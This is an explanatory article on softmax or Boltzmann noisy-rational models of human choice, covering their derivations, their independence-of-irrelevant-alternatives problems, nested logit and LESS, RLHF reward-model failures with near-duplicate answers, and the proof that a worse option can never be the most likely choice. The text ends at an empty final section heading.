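# Noisy-rational (softmax or Boltzmann) models of human choice and their limits in predicting suboptimal decisions

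## The noisy-rational model of choice

The noisy-rational model is a formula for predicting how likely a person is to choose each available action. It gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions that are better for the person. Economists usually call it the logit model. Machine-learning researchers call it softmax or Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics with the same form. Roboticists use it to anticipate what a nearby human will do. Others use it to infer what a person wants from their choices, and most methods for training AI systems on human preferences assume some version of it.

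The noisy-rational model relaxes the older assumption that people always take the best available action. It assumes that people usually choose the best action but sometimes make mistakes, and that worse mistakes are less likely.

### The formula

An action is anything the person could do at the moment of choice, such as braking at a yellow light. A reward is a number for how good an outcome is for that person, in dollars, points or whatever unit the modeller picks. Many actions can turn out in more than one way, so the model works with expected reward: multiply each possible reward by its probability and add up the results. With R(a) for the expected reward of action a, the model is

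P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses action a. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, so the result is always positive, even when the power is negative. The denominator sums over every available action a′, including a, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The rationality coefficient β can be zero or any positive number (many robotics papers write it as θ). At β = 0, every exponential equals 1, so all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the exponential of the best action becomes much larger than the others, and the probability of choosing that action approaches 1.

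With only two actions, a and b, dividing top and bottom by exp(βR(a)) gives a simpler form:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b))))

The predicted probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the value gap, the difference between their expected rewards, so adding $1,000 to both options doesn't change it. The unit of reward does matter, because β multiplies the reward. A β of 0.1 for rewards in dollars becomes 0.001 for the same rewards in cents. So a value of β from one experiment means little in another unless the rewards are on the same scale.

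Researchers interpret the noise in different ways. In the robotics paper *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) attribute it to limits on time and computing power. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) ties β to satisficing, the habit of settling for good enough. A person who accepts a smaller shortfall from the best expected reward has a higher β, and β goes to infinity as the shortfall goes to zero.

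### A sure $100 or a gamble on $130

Suppose a person can choose between $100 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of $130 and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected reward is $100 for the first option and 0.8 × $130 = $104 for the gamble. Taking the sure money is therefore the suboptimal action, meaning the one with the lower expected reward.

With β = 0.1, the exponent for the gap is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the model predicts that a person will choose the gamble with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. With β = 1, the exponent is 4 and the probability is about 98%. If the choice were between a certain $100 and a certain $130, the gap would be $30, and even a person with β = 0.1 would take the larger sum about 95% of the time. That seems to describe fairly well how people handle easy choices.

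Modellers seldom know β in advance, so they fit it to data, usually by choosing the value that maximizes the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the choices people actually made. Suppose ten people face the gamble independently and seven take it. Under β = 0.1, the likelihood is 0.599⁷ × 0.401³, or about 0.0018. Under β = 1, it is only about 0.000005, because three people refused even though the model gives each person only about a 2% chance of refusing. The best fit is β ≈ 0.21, where the model gives each person a 70% chance of taking the gamble.

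A related measure, the KL divergence, compares the predicted frequencies with the observed ones. It is the sum, over all actions, of the observed frequency times the logarithm of the observed frequency divided by the predicted frequency. Zero means a perfect match, and larger numbers mean a worse one. For the ten people above, it is about 0.02 at β = 0.1, about 0.61 at β = 1, and zero at the best fit.

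Unlike those ten invented people, real people offered this choice tend to take the sure $100, as Kwon and colleagues note. The same team points out in a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab that no value of β makes a suboptimal action the most likely one. Noise can therefore explain why some people pass up the extra $4, but it has trouble explaining why most do. When most people err in the same direction, the error is systematic and does not average out over many choices, and the noisy-rational model has no term for it.

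"Error" here is relative to the reward function, which counts dollars. Someone who badly needs $100 and has little use for another $30 may be choosing well by their own standards. A robot or forecaster that has to predict the choice from dollar amounts faces the same problem whether or not the choice is a mistake for that person.

### Where the formula came from

The model's earliest source is in mathematical psychology, where R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice in 1959. The axiom implies that the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. As described in *LESS is More* (2020), making desirability an exponential function of reward turns Luce's rule into the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which is the formula above with β included in the reward.

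Economists arrived at the same formula with a different interpretation. Daniel McFadden wanted to predict how people travel to work. His paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated as a working paper in 1972 and published in 1974, splits the value of an option into a part that the analyst can compute from data and a part that the analyst cannot observe. Each traveller takes the option with the highest total value. Under a particular assumption about how the unobserved part varies, the share of travellers choosing each option follows the exponential formula. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000), the psychologists treated individual choice as random, while McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's lack of information.

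The two interpretations give identical predictions but explain "worse" choices differently. In McFadden's interpretation, when a commuter takes the slower bus, the analyst has missed something, perhaps the commuter's dislike of parking, and the commuter has made no mistake. Robotics researchers mostly adopted the formula with the other interpretation, in which the person has made a mistake.

McFadden also tested the model publicly by forecasting demand for BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before it opened. His team surveyed travellers and fitted the model to their existing choices. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later conceded in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk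 to a station and how many would keep using the bus. The near-perfect match therefore somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, but the forecast was still far better than the official one. The team could forecast demand for a new kind of transport only because the model describes options by attributes, such as cost and waiting time, that new and existing services share.

Wise and Hausman (1978) wrote in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* that conditional logit was already the most widely used method for analysing choices among several alternatives. They attributed its popularity to its computational simplicity, but proposed a replacement because of logit's assumptions about similar options.

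Cognitive scientists later put the formula to another use. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wanted to explain how people guess one another's goals. Their hypothesis was that an observer assumes the other person is noisily rational, computes how probable the observed movements would be under each possible goal, and combines this with a prior judgment of how likely each goal was to begin with. That is Bayes' rule:

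P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The first factor on the right comes from the noisy-rational model. A high β fits an agent very well if it takes the shortest path and very badly if it wanders. A low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each alien was heading for, across 99 stimuli. In some mazes the wall had a gap. If an alien walked around the wall when the gap offered a shortcut to goal B, viewers rated B as less likely. The model predicts this because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut. The version of the model that best matched the ratings also allowed the alien to change goals along the way.

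This is good evidence about how people interpret behaviour in a simple maze, but much weaker evidence about how people behave, because the experimenters drew the paths that the aliens followed. Observers can wrongly assume that others are noisily rational.

### From one choice to a whole trajectory

Driving across a city takes hundreds of linked choices, so researchers need a version of the model for sequences of choices. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which road segment the car is on. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

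One way to extend the model is to apply it afresh at every step. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the common form:

π(s, a) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

Here π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s. Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting optimally afterward, so the formula accounts for future rewards. When each action leads to a known next state, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

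The other way treats the entire trajectory as a single choice among all possible trajectories:

P(ζ) = exp(βR(ζ)) / Σ exp(βR(ζ′))

where ζ is a trajectory and R(ζ) the sum of the rewards along it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this version for reward inference, which means working backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function that best explains it.

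The two versions can give the same route different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, where the first fork separates route 3 from a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. The trajectory version gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step version splits the probability evenly at each fork, so route 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. If route 1 is very slightly better than the other two, the step-by-step version makes the better turn more likely at each fork but still gives route 3 nearly twice the probability of route 1.

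To test their version, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and defined its reward as a weighted sum of those counts. The model needs no separate β, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. They fitted the model by adjusting the weights to raise the likelihood of the drivers' actual routes. If the model predicts more left turns on average than the drivers made, the procedure lowers the weight on left turns. It stops when the predicted counts equal the observed ones.

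They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the remaining 7,403:

| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Step-by-step noisy-rational | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Trajectory noisy-rational | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Both noisy versions do moderately better than assuming the fastest route, and the gap between them is small. The trajectory version does give higher probability to the routes that drivers took. Its average log probability was −6.85 against −7.91, which with natural logarithms is nearly three times the probability on a typical trip.

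The 2008 method handles random outcomes only approximately, by assuming that they have little effect on behaviour. A later refinement, maximum causal entropy, handles them properly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from demonstrations) in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why engineers adopted it

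Kwon and colleagues attributed the model's popularity in robotics to its simplicity. Once the modeller has a reward function, only one number remains to be fitted, and a handful of observed choices is enough to estimate it roughly. The obvious alternative is to learn human behaviour directly from recordings, without assuming what people are trying to achieve. Kwon and colleagues considered such methods promising but thought they needed a lot of data, which is a serious drawback when collecting each data point requires a person and a robot in the same room.

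A model built on goals can also predict behaviour in situations that nobody has recorded. If a driver dislikes left turns in one part of town, the model predicts that the driver will avoid them in another. Ziebart and colleagues relied on this when they learned a single set of weights from trips to many destinations. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used the same property to predict what an agent would do in a new setting or after the obstacles changed. A table of past behaviour cannot be used this way, because it has no entry for a state nobody has observed. The model's predictions are only as good as its reward function, so a wrong guess about what the driver cares about carries over to new situations too.

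The formula can also be applied to many kinds of choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the field should move past it, calls it the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. The paper lists extensions from physical actions to stated comparisons between options, reward functions written by designers, and sentences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making for the comparisons that developers collect to train AI systems, usually with a single fixed β. With a fixed β, the model assumes that a labeller guessing between two nearly incomprehensible answers is just as reliable as one comparing two short, simple ones.

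## Why the probabilities are exponential, and the assumption about similar options

Many formulas could describe a person who usually chooses well but sometimes doesn't. For example, a modeller could assume that the person takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the options. The case for exponentials is that several derivations, starting from different assumptions about choice, lead to the same formula. These derivations also explain why the formula makes strange predictions when some options are nearly identical.

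### Odds that depend only on the value gap

The odds between two actions are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the property that these odds stay the same when other actions are added or removed. The 90% rule lacks this property. With one good action and one bad one, the rule gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, so the odds are 19 to 1. If a third action better than both is added, the first two get about 3.3% each, and the odds between them fall to 1 to 1.

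IIA alone gives only Luce's rule of choice in proportion to desirability. The exponential needs a further assumption, that the odds depend only on the value gap. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, puts both assumptions into one condition:

P(a) / P(b) = ψ(R(a) − R(b))

Here ψ is an unknown function that is the same for every pair of actions and every set of alternatives. Now take three actions, a, b and c. The odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. With x for the gap between a and b, and y for the gap between b and c, that means

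ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y)

If a $1 gap gives odds of 2 to 1, a $2 gap must give 4 to 1 and a $3 gap 8 to 1. A 50-cent gap must give √2 to 1, because two such gaps make a dollar. The same reasoning determines ψ for every fraction of a dollar. If better actions always get higher probability, ψ is increasing, so its values at those fractions determine its values at all other amounts. ψ(x) must therefore equal exp(βx) for some β above zero. In the example, β is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per dollar.

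The assumption about gaps is strong because it makes the odds of choosing $2 over $1 the same as the odds of choosing $1,002 over $1,001. That may be reasonable if the reward already measures how much the money matters to the person, but it is doubtful if the reward is just the dollar amount.

The argument also needs the third action. With only two, there is no chain of odds to keep consistent, and Pitis notes that any increasing function of the value gap satisfies the condition. A modeller could, for example, use the normal bell curve. Suppose both curves give odds of 2 to 1 for a $1 gap. For a $3 gap, the exponential formula predicts that people will choose the better option 88.9% of the time, and the bell curve predicts 90.2%. Few experiments could distinguish these predictions. But for a $10 gap, the exponential formula predicts one mistake in about 1,000 choices, and the bell curve predicts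 one in about 120,000. This matters for training AI systems on human preferences, because the people who label the data usually compare two answers at a time, and IIA gives no reason to prefer the exponential formula for such comparisons.

### Noise with a particular shape

McFadden's derivation treats the unobserved part of each option's value as noise. It assumes the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Under the standard Gumbel distribution, the noise falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)).

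Let each option's score be βR(a) plus its noise, and suppose the person takes the highest score. To find the probability that a wins, multiply the probability density of a scoring exactly t by the probability that every other option scores less, and add up over all t. With S for the sum of exp(βR(a′)) over all the options, the exponentials combine into

P(a) = ∫ exp(βR(a)) exp(−t) exp(−S exp(−t)) dt = exp(βR(a)) / S

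which is the noisy-rational model. This derivation gives β a concrete meaning. The standard deviation of the noise, in units of reward, is about 1.28/β. A person with β = 0.1 per dollar, who takes the $104 gamble over the sure $100 about 60% of the time, behaves as if misjudging each option by about $13.

John Yellott proved in 1977 that if the noise terms are independent, share one distribution and add to the values, then with three or more options only Gumbel noise satisfies IIA. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, also credit McFadden with a proof, but they write that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should have this shape. Pitis mentions one possible reason, which is that repeatedly taking the largest of several noisy estimates can produce errors that are roughly Gumbel. Nobody has yet turned this into an exact argument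 for decisions with many steps.

### Weighing reward against the cost of deciding

Another group of derivations treats the randomness as the best a limited decision-maker can do. These use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(P) = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and reaches log n when n actions are equally likely. Suppose a decision-maker picks probabilities to maximise expected reward plus an entropy bonus:

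Σ P(a)R(a) + (1/β)H(P)

At the maximum, R(a) − (1/β) log P(a) must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would raise the total. Solving for P(a) gives the noisy-rational formula again. In the example with β = 0.1, always taking the gamble scores 104. Taking it 60% of the time lowers the expected reward to $102.39 but adds a bonus of 6.74, for a total of about 109.13, the highest possible.

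*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes a cost of changing one's behaviour, which may seem less odd than a reward for being unpredictable. An antelope that weighs every escape route before running will probably get eaten, so it does better to stop deliberating early. The cost of narrowing the possibilities to a particular outcome must depend only on that outcome's probability, be higher for less probable outcomes, and be the same whether the narrowing takes one step or two. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability meets all three conditions, and Ortega and Braun call the multiplier 1/β.

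The decision-maker starts with habitual probabilities P₀(a) and maximises expected reward minus the cost of moving away from them. That cost is 1/β times the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. The result is

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) exp(βR(a))

This is the plain noisy-rational model when the habits favour no action over any other. Otherwise, a person with β = 0 follows habit instead of choosing uniformly at random, which seems a more realistic description of a tired commuter, for example.

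Matějka and McKay locate the cost elsewhere. Their decision-maker doesn't know what the options are worth and can pay to find out, like a firm deciding how long to interview job candidates and what to ask them. The price is λ for each unit by which the information reduces entropy, meaning uncertainty about the payoffs. The best strategy produces choices with probabilities

P(a) = exp((R(a) + α(a))/λ) / Σ exp((R(a′) + α(a′))/λ)

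so 1/λ takes the place of β. The term α(a) is larger for options that looked promising beforehand. As information becomes more expensive, choices depend less on actual payoffs and more on those first impressions. The α terms cancel, leaving the plain formula, when the person has no way to tell the options apart in advance.

This derivation explains the noise better than simply assuming a Gumbel distribution does, but the exponential still comes from the choice of information cost. A cost based on entropy leads to exponentials because entropy contains a logarithm. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for given prior beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random noise to each option's value and picks the option with the largest total.

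### Deriving the probabilities and the bonus together

Designers of artificial agents often use both the noisy-rational formula and the entropy bonus. The bonus conflicts with standard expected utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. In the running example, that average is $102.39, but with the bonus the agent values its position at about $109.13.

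Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. A lottery run by the environment is worth only its average, but an agent that can choose for itself may value having the options. He applies the usual axioms of expected utility to chance. For choice, he assumes that the condition on odds described above holds, that better actions get higher probability, and that improving an option never lowers the value of the menu. He also adds an axiom, Value IIA, under which the probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. With at least three actions, these assumptions together imply both the exponential formula and the entropy bonus.

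We can check the same relation with the two options from the example. Removing the gamble lowers the value of the menu from $109.13 to $100, a loss of $9.13. The theorem's formula for the probability of choosing an action is 1 − exp(−β × loss), which gives 1 − exp(−0.913), or about 60%, as before.

Pitis concedes that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it. He also says that he uses his axioms prescriptively, as requirements on what an agent should do, whereas Luce wanted to model what people do. So the theorem gives a designer who accepts the axioms a reason to build an agent that chooses this way, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Pitis takes the convergence of so many derivations on the formula as a sign of its structural importance. That seems fair as a point about mathematics, but the number of derivations has no bearing on whether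 people's choices satisfy IIA.

### What choices cannot reveal about β

None of the derivations gives a value for β, and choices alone can't determine it, because choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward.

Suppose one person picks coffee over tea 73% of the time and another does so 95% of the time. In the model, β times the value gap is about 1 for the first person and about 3 for the second. The second person may have a stronger preference for coffee, or may have the same preference and make fewer mistakes. Observing more of these choices won't show which. A researcher has to fix the scale of the rewards some other way, for instance by stating them in dollars and assuming that dollars are what people care about. Pitis calls claims about the "right" level of randomness vacuous without such a scale.

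In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's preferences between answers and then train a language model to earn high reward. They usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, which makes this the same problem as Ortega and Braun's, with the starting model in place of habit. Only the ratio of the reward scale to the strength of the penalty affects the result, so searching over both settings separately wastes computing time.

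### Ten paraphrases and one different answer

Gérard Debreu criticised IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and economists now usually illustrate the problem with an example about buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its paint. IIA requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a third. The probability of driving therefore falls from a half to a third, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color.

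Pitis gives a version for language models, in which a model has eleven candidate answers of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of one another and the eleventh is different. The formula gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the different answer about 9%. Somebody who saw only two distinct answers would expect 50% each. Changing β doesn't help, because it cancels out when the values are equal. To bring the different answer up to 50%, the modeller would have to raise its value by log(10)/β, a large enough gap for it to win 91% of head-to-head choices against any one paraphrase. A reward function fitted to data with that 50% split would therefore give the different answer an advantage it doesn't have.

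The fault lies in the assumption that the noise terms are independent. Whatever makes someone like one paraphrase today will also make them like the other nine. The probit model that Wise and Hausman proposed in 1978 deals with this by letting the noise of similar options move together. McFadden's repair, nested logit, keeps the exponentials and sorts the options into groups called nests. Within nest k, the person chooses by the usual formula with a coefficient β_k. The nest as a whole has the value

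I(k) = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k R(a))

where the sum covers the options in the nest. The person picks a nest with probability proportional to exp(μI(k)). The number μ sets how strongly choices between nests follow value. If μ equals β_k for every nest, the model reduces to the ordinary one.

In the example with eleven answers, the paraphrases go in one nest and the different answer in another. The total probability of the paraphrases is 10^r / (10^r + 1), where r is μ divided by the β of their nest. With r = 1, this is 91% again. It falls to 76% with r = 0.5 and 56% with r = 0.1, approaching 50% as r approaches zero. Somebody has to decide beforehand which answers belong together, and IIA still holds within each nest. Pitis says that, as far as he knows, using nested logit in RLHF remains an open direction.

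In Matějka and McKay's model, the best strategy for someone who knows from the start that two options have the same payoff is to ignore the duplicate. The model therefore handles the blue bus without nests, but only for people who already know that the buses are the same.

### Similar motions

Sorting options into nests doesn't work well for a robot arm, whose possible paths blend into one another without clear boundaries. *LESS is More* proposes a model for this case, called LESS, which reduces the probability of a trajectory according to how many similar ones exist:

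P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′)

The similarity function s is largest when two trajectories have the same features, such as distance from a table, and falls off along a bell curve as the features differ. The sum runs over all trajectories ζ′ and becomes an integral when there is a continuum of them. Suppose one path leads left around an obstacle and three nearly identical paths lead right, all equally good. The noisy-rational model gives the left path a probability of 25%. LESS divides the weight of each right-hand path by three, which raises the left path's probability to 50%.

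Bobu and her coauthors tested this online with 77 people who passed an attention check. One group saw a left path and a right path of equal length, plus a bad path through the obstacle, and 47.5% chose left. A different group of 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the noisy-rational model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% went left, which differs significantly from the noisy-rational prediction but not from the LESS one, though a test with only 37 people could easily miss a modest error in LESS. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

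The difference also affects reward inference. The noisy-rational model learns too little from a demonstrated path that resembles many others, because the good alternatives make the demonstration look less informative, and too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference worked better when it used the model that had generated the data, so LESS helps only if people choose the way it assumes.

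Results with a real robot were mixed. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers inferred each person's preferences from one demonstration. Listing every possible path was impossible, so they compared each demonstration with random samples of paths. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the noisy-rational model across samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the advantage disappeared at 300. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the noisy-rational model was more consistent. They didn't know the participants' true preferences, so they couldn't tell which model inferred them more accurately.

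### Near-duplicates in preference training

Similar options can cause more problems when developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on people's choices. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *RLHF and IIA*, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 simulate human annotators, asking it for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time.

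The researchers trained one reward model on 800 queries, each with one answer from each source. On new pairs it picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, which is about the best it could do when annotators disagreed 70 to 30. They trained a second reward model on 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

The annotators' tastes hadn't changed. They still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but they now divided those choices among three similar answers, so each got roughly 23% if the split was even. The lone GPT-3.5 answer got about 30%. A model that assumes IIA can explain this only by scoring the short GPT-3.5 answer higher than each GPT-4 answer. Adding more answers of the kind people prefer therefore lowers that kind's score.

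The annotators were simulated and the reported numbers come from one prompt, although Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the simulation or the prompt, so real annotators who treat similar answers as interchangeable would cause the same failure. Standard reward learning from pairs avoids this failure because a pair has no third answer to take votes from a similar one.

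Some other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, uses the language model's own probability of writing a message as the reward for that message. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has ten equivalent phrasings, and 40% prefer another. If the second idea also has ten phrasings, the trained model expresses the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has a hundred phrasings, the figure drops to 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to write them.

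### When a worse option helps a better one

The failures so far come from options that take too much probability away from dissimilar ones. In the attraction effect, a new option increases the probability of an existing one. In the classic experiment, reported in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had students choose among products such as cars, beers and restaurants that differed on two attributes. One option might be better on quality and the other on price. They then added a decoy that was worse than the first option in every respect that mattered, but not worse than the second in every respect. Few people want such a decoy, but adding it tended to raise the share of the option that beat it.

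The noisy-rational model instead predicts that adding a decoy lowers the probabilities of both original options by the same proportion. If the two options start at 50% each and the decoy has half the weight of either, the new probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%.

A different noise distribution can't fix this. In any random utility model, each option has a total value on a given occasion, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Adding a decoy doesn't change the totals of the other two options, so someone who would have taken one of them either still takes it or switches to the decoy. Nobody moves from the second option to the first, so the first option's share can't rise.

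Nested logit and LESS, which correct for similar options, make the prediction worse. They predict that the decoy takes its share mostly from the option it most resembles, but that option gained share in the experiment. Matějka and McKay's model allows an added option to raise the probability of another, because the addition can change what is worth finding out. But the model doesn't explain the effect of a decoy that is plainly worse from the start, since the decision-maker would never choose it and would have no reason to investigate anything differently.

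## The ceiling on the probability of a worse action

In a noisy-rational model, a worse action is never more likely than a better one, however noisy the person, so the worse of two options can't get more than half the probability. This limit is more basic than the one shown by the decoy experiments, which require a third option. It is a problem whenever most people take the option with the lower expected reward, as they tend to with the sure $100. The calculations in this section are original unless a source is cited, and their numbers are invented unless stated otherwise.

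### The proof

Suppose an action a has m strictly better alternatives, and β ≥ 0. For each better action b, R(b) > R(a), so βR(b) ≥ βR(a). The exponential function is increasing, so exp(βR(b)) ≥ exp(βR(a)). Both probabilities have the same denominator, so P(b) ≥ P(a).

Together, a and its better alternatives make up m + 1 actions, each with a probability of at least P(a). Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

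P(a) ≤ 1/(m + 1)

The second-best action has a probability of at most 1/2, and the third-best at most 1/3, however many worse options there are. An action reaches its ceiling only when β = 0 and there are no worse options.

The limit can be much lower for particular rewards. If three options are worth 100, 99 and 0, the middle one gets 48.6% at β = 0.05, which is close to its ceiling of a half. If they are worth 100, 50 and 0, it never gets more than a third. The same is true of any three options where the middle reward is at least as far from the best as from the worst. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, prove this for a game in which the middle reward is twice as far from the best as from the worst. In that game, no β can produce a split of 62%, 35% and 3% from best to worst, even though that split puts the actions in the right order.

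The ceiling applies to the probability of choosing the worse option, so the observed share in a small sample can exceed it by luck. If each of ten people has an even chance of taking the worse option, seven or more will take it about 17% of the time. The chance that seventeen or more out of twenty will take it is about 0.13%, and any β above zero makes that chance smaller. A handful of people choosing badly is therefore weak evidence against the model, while a large majority in a reasonably large sample is strong evidence.

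### Mixed populations and random slips

Letting β vary across people does not raise the ceiling. Suppose half the population has β = 0.1 and half has β = 1, and everyone chooses between the sure $100 and the gamble worth $104. The first group takes the sure money 40% of the time and the second about 2% of the time, for an average of 21%. In any mixture, each group's probability is at most 1/(m + 1), so the average is too.

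The argument also covers a single person whose β varies. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant β with a function of the state, on the grounds that people are less reliable at some moments and tasks than at others. This should fit behaviour better than a constant, but the ceiling still holds in every state as long as β is never negative.

Adding slips doesn't help either. Suppose that with probability ε the person picks blindly among all n options, and otherwise follows the model. The probability of a is then

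(1 − ε)P(a) + ε/n

There are at least m + 1 options, so 1/n is also no larger than 1/(m + 1), and the total stays under the ceiling. If 10% of choices are slips, the mixed population above takes the sure money 24% of the time instead of 21%.

Slips can raise the probability of a worse action above the ceiling if they tend to land on one option, such as the button nearest the person's hand. But such slips are a systematic error, and the modeller has to know which option they tend to land on.

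### Noise that treats options differently

The proof uses only one property of the exponential formula, which is that better actions get at least as much probability as worse ones. Economists call this monotonicity. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, adopt it as an axiom and prove that it holds whenever the noise terms are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The independent Gumbel noise behind logit meets that condition, as does normally distributed noise with equal variances and equal correlations, so replacing logit with that kind of probit does not change the ceiling.

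A worse option can exceed the ceiling only if the noise affects the options differently. Goeree and colleagues give an example in which one option is worth 1, another is worth 2, and only the first has noise. The noise is +2 with probability 0.85 and about −11.3 otherwise, so it averages zero. The worse option therefore scores 3, and is chosen, 85% of the time. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that noise that affects options differently can reproduce any set of choice frequencies in which every option is sometimes chosen. It is enough to let the distribution of the noise differ between options while keeping the noise independent, or to let the noise be correlated across options while keeping the distribution the same for each.

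Because this freedom lets the model match any choice frequencies, Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game is uninformative without strong restrictions on the noise. Goeree and colleagues restored testable predictions by requiring monotonicity, which also restored the ceiling. With three options of different value, this requirement rules out five-sixths of the possible choice frequencies, because better options must be chosen more often. As of 2005, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that uneven noise makes people's choices violate monotonicity.

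Less contrived models can also raise the ceiling for some options. If ten of eleven answers are paraphrases of each other, nested logit can give the eleventh nearly half the probability, even when it is very slightly worse than the others and its softmax ceiling is 1/11. If two of three routes share a first turn, the step-by-step model of trajectories can give nearly half to the third, even when it is very slightly worse than the others and its softmax ceiling is 1/3. Neither model raises the ceiling in a plain choice between two options.

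### What happens to β in fitting

Fitting makes the consequences easy to see. Let f(a) be the share of people who chose action a. The average log-likelihood per choice is

L(β) = β Σ f(a)R(a) − log Σ exp(βR(a))

and its slope with respect to β is

Σ f(a)R(a) − Σ P(a)R(a)

The first sum is the average expected reward of the choices people made, and the second is the average that the model predicts. Raising β improves the fit if people did better than the model predicts, and lowering it improves the fit if they did worse. The best β makes the two averages equal.

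When seven of ten people take the gamble, the average expected reward across all ten is 0.7 × $104 + 0.3 × $100 = $102.80. The model's average is also $102.80 at β ≈ 0.21, which is why that value was the best fit earlier.

If seven of the ten take the sure $100, the average falls to $101.20. The model's average is $102 at β = 0, where it splits people evenly, and it never falls as β rises. Pitis proves this for sequences of decisions as well as single ones. No permitted β brings the model's average down to $101.20, so the fit gives the lowest one, β = 0. It gives β = 0 whenever a majority takes the worse of two options, whether that majority is 51% or 99%.

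With three or more options, the best-fitting β can be positive and the model can still predict choices poorly. Suppose options worth 100, 99 and 0 are chosen by 20%, 75% and 5% of people. Because few people choose the option worth 0, the average reward is high and the best fit is β ≈ 0.022. The model then predicts shares of 48%, 47% and 5%. It is right about the option worth 0, but it predicts that slightly fewer people will choose the option worth 99 than the one worth 100, when 75% chose the former and only 20% the latter.

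### The smallest possible loss

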